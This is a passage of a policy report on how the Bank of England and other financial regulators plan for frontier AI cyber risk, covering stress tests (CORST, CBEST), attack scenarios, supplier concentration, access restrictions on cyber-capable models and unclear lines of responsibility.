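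An attack could reach banks directly or through a supplier that many of them use, and interrupt payments, trading or customers' access to their money. AI could also cause outages without an attack, because it finds so many flaws that need fixing, and some fixes cause failures. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 bugs in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. If a bank installs 50 software fixes a month and one in 500 causes an outage, it has an outage about every ten months. If the number of fixes rises twentyfold and the error rate stays the same, it has two outages a month.

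The July report sets out three scenarios, which differ in how much AI's hacking ability improves, how fast criminals gain access to it, and how quickly firms repair their systems. In the best case, defenders keep up but the work strains them. In an intermediate case, the large firms are well protected, but a failure at a shared supplier disrupts several of them. In the worst case, unrepaired flaws pile up and attackers exploit the same ones at many firms. The Bank gave no probabilities or loss estimates, so the scenarios help firms think about what to protect but not how much to spend.

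The Bank planned more practical steps alongside its November report, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). It will include frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, in its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST). The financial authorities were to rehearse their response to several simultaneous AI-related incidents in December 2026. The Bank is also updating CBEST, its programme of simulated attacks. In July it started a forum where large banks and operators of payment and trading systems share what they learn about using frontier AI for defence. The Treasury, the FCA and the National Cyber Security Centre also take part.

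| Activity | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| CBEST | Whether skilled testers can break into one firm's defended systems | What happens if several firms fail together |
| CORST in 2027 | How firms would respond to a disruption, and how it could spread | How likely the disruption is |
| December exercise | Whether the authorities agree on who does what | Whether banks can restore their systems |
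| Information forum | Which defensive uses of AI work for the largest firms | How smaller firms would cope |

CBEST could be especially useful here because its testers face real defenders. If they used the latest models, regulators would learn how those models perform against such defenders, which the AI Security Institute's tests could not show.

The Bank of England's Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST) has a modest record of results. The test is voluntary and exploratory, with no pass mark. The Bank's CORST page lists two versions before the 2026 test. After the 2022 test, on corrupted data in a retail payment system, the Financial Policy Committee changed the limit it sets for disruption to payments. The 2026 test covers the failure of a cloud company, which is a sensible choice because three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms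 reported in the Bank and FCA survey.

In the regulators' research, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. Only about 100 firms completed the whole 2026 survey, and their answers were self-reported, so the figure shows that firms are worried but is weak evidence of how ready they are. KPMG (2026) found that more than nine in ten banking executives thought they could withstand a large AI disruption, though about half had run only one test of it and over a quarter had run none. KPMG sells advice on this, but its finding is consistent with CBEST, where firms also overrated themselves.

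### The Fed, the ECB and the Financial Stability Board

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, reacted to Mythos within days, calling the heads of large banks to a meeting about it in April. In May the FCA, the Bank of England and the British Treasury warned in a joint statement that frontier models could already outperform a skilled human attacker while working faster and at lower cost. They told firms to make sure their boards understood the risk, fix security flaws faster, check their suppliers and rehearse recovery. The industry group that works with the Bank published guidance in June.

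Apart from this, the Fed has studied AI mainly for its effects on productivity, jobs and interest rates. In February 2025 Governor Michael Barr described two hypothetical futures, one in which AI improves gradually and one in which it brings transformative change. The Fed does not seem to have published anything like the Bank of England's calculation of a fall in AI shares, though American banks are closer to the companies involved.

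The ECB's reverse stress test would suit AI well because banks could ask how AI might cause a given loss without first agreeing on how quickly AI will improve. The European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body chaired by the ECB's president, published its own warning about frontier AI in July, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026).

The EU also moved faster than Britain on suppliers. In November 2025 European regulators designated nineteen technology companies as critical to the financial sector, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Britain had designated none by April 2026. In July Bailey told the Treasury Committee that he expected the first designations within days. UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, has told its members that the Bank expects other important suppliers to be resilient too.

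The Financial Stability Board coordinates regulators from the G20 countries and some others, but cannot make them act. In June 2026 it proposed twelve practices for the responsible use of AI by financial firms. In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, urging firms to "prepare for more severe scenarios" in which many of them fail together (Martin 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). He also warned that the risks "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). Bailey is also governor of the Bank of England, so the Board's agreement with the Bank adds little independent support for the Bank's view.

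Bailey's international concern is partly about who can use the strongest cyber models. Developers limited these models to trusted partners, which kept them from criminals but also from many defenders. In *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, Bailey (2026) accepted that some restriction was important and called for more progress on international cooperation. He did not expect restrictions to protect banks for long. The July report cites evidence that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

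### Severity, changing models and owners

The Bank made its cyber scenarios more severe after Mythos. In April Breeden had promised only to work AI into the tests. By July Bailey thought the tests should give more weight to many firms failing at once, and the December exercise followed that advice. The Bank responded better than the oil specialists who did not model a closure of the Strait of Hormuz.

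The Bank has been less demanding about financial losses. The Systemic Risk Centre had already complained that the Bank's stress tests tend to reassure. Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026) reports that in November the Financial Policy Committee planned to lower some capital floors while warning that AI debt, energy prices and government borrowing could cause trouble together. The committee argues that banks have passed severe tests and that the changes will make their capital easier to use in a crisis. It also kept its 13% benchmark for major banks' capital. This argument is reasonable for the shocks the Bank has tested, but the Bank has not yet tested displacement.

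Changes in AI models during the test will be a problem for the 2027 CORST. The Bank launched the 2026 test in April and will publish the findings in summer 2027. On the same timetable, the next test's findings will come in summer 2028, about fifteen months after it starts. On METR's trend, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow about elevenfold in that time. The Bank can reduce the problem by basing the scenario on what stops working and for how long. A bank that can operate for three days without its main payment system can do so whichever model the attacker used. Unlike the rule for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the Bank's scenarios are not written into regulations, so its staff can change them in weeks.

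The forum could pass on lessons more quickly, but they would help only if its members follow them. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* page states that the forum's publications create no new regulatory expectations. The regulators' consultation on managing cyber risk, open until 26 February 2027, would explain existing rules without adding any.

The plans are weakest on who is in charge. In June, Hillier asked Bailey who was in the lead. Bailey called cyber resilience "inherently a shared responsibility" between regulators, government and national security authorities, and mentioned in a footnote that the Treasury was the lead department. The three authorities that shared responsibility at the time of the 2004 banking exercise had also left this question open. Supervisors can make an individual firm fix what a CBEST test finds, but nobody has an equally clear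 duty to fix weaknesses in the system as a whole.

One such weakness is that banks have no substitute if their main systems are destroyed. Bailey wrote in July that the Bank was considering whether firms should be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch, or whether the industry needed a "stand-in facility" to provide a minimum service. Such a facility would be a backstop, like the Fed's lending facilities for the year 2000, but would take much longer to build. The Bank would first have to decide who should pay for it and run it.
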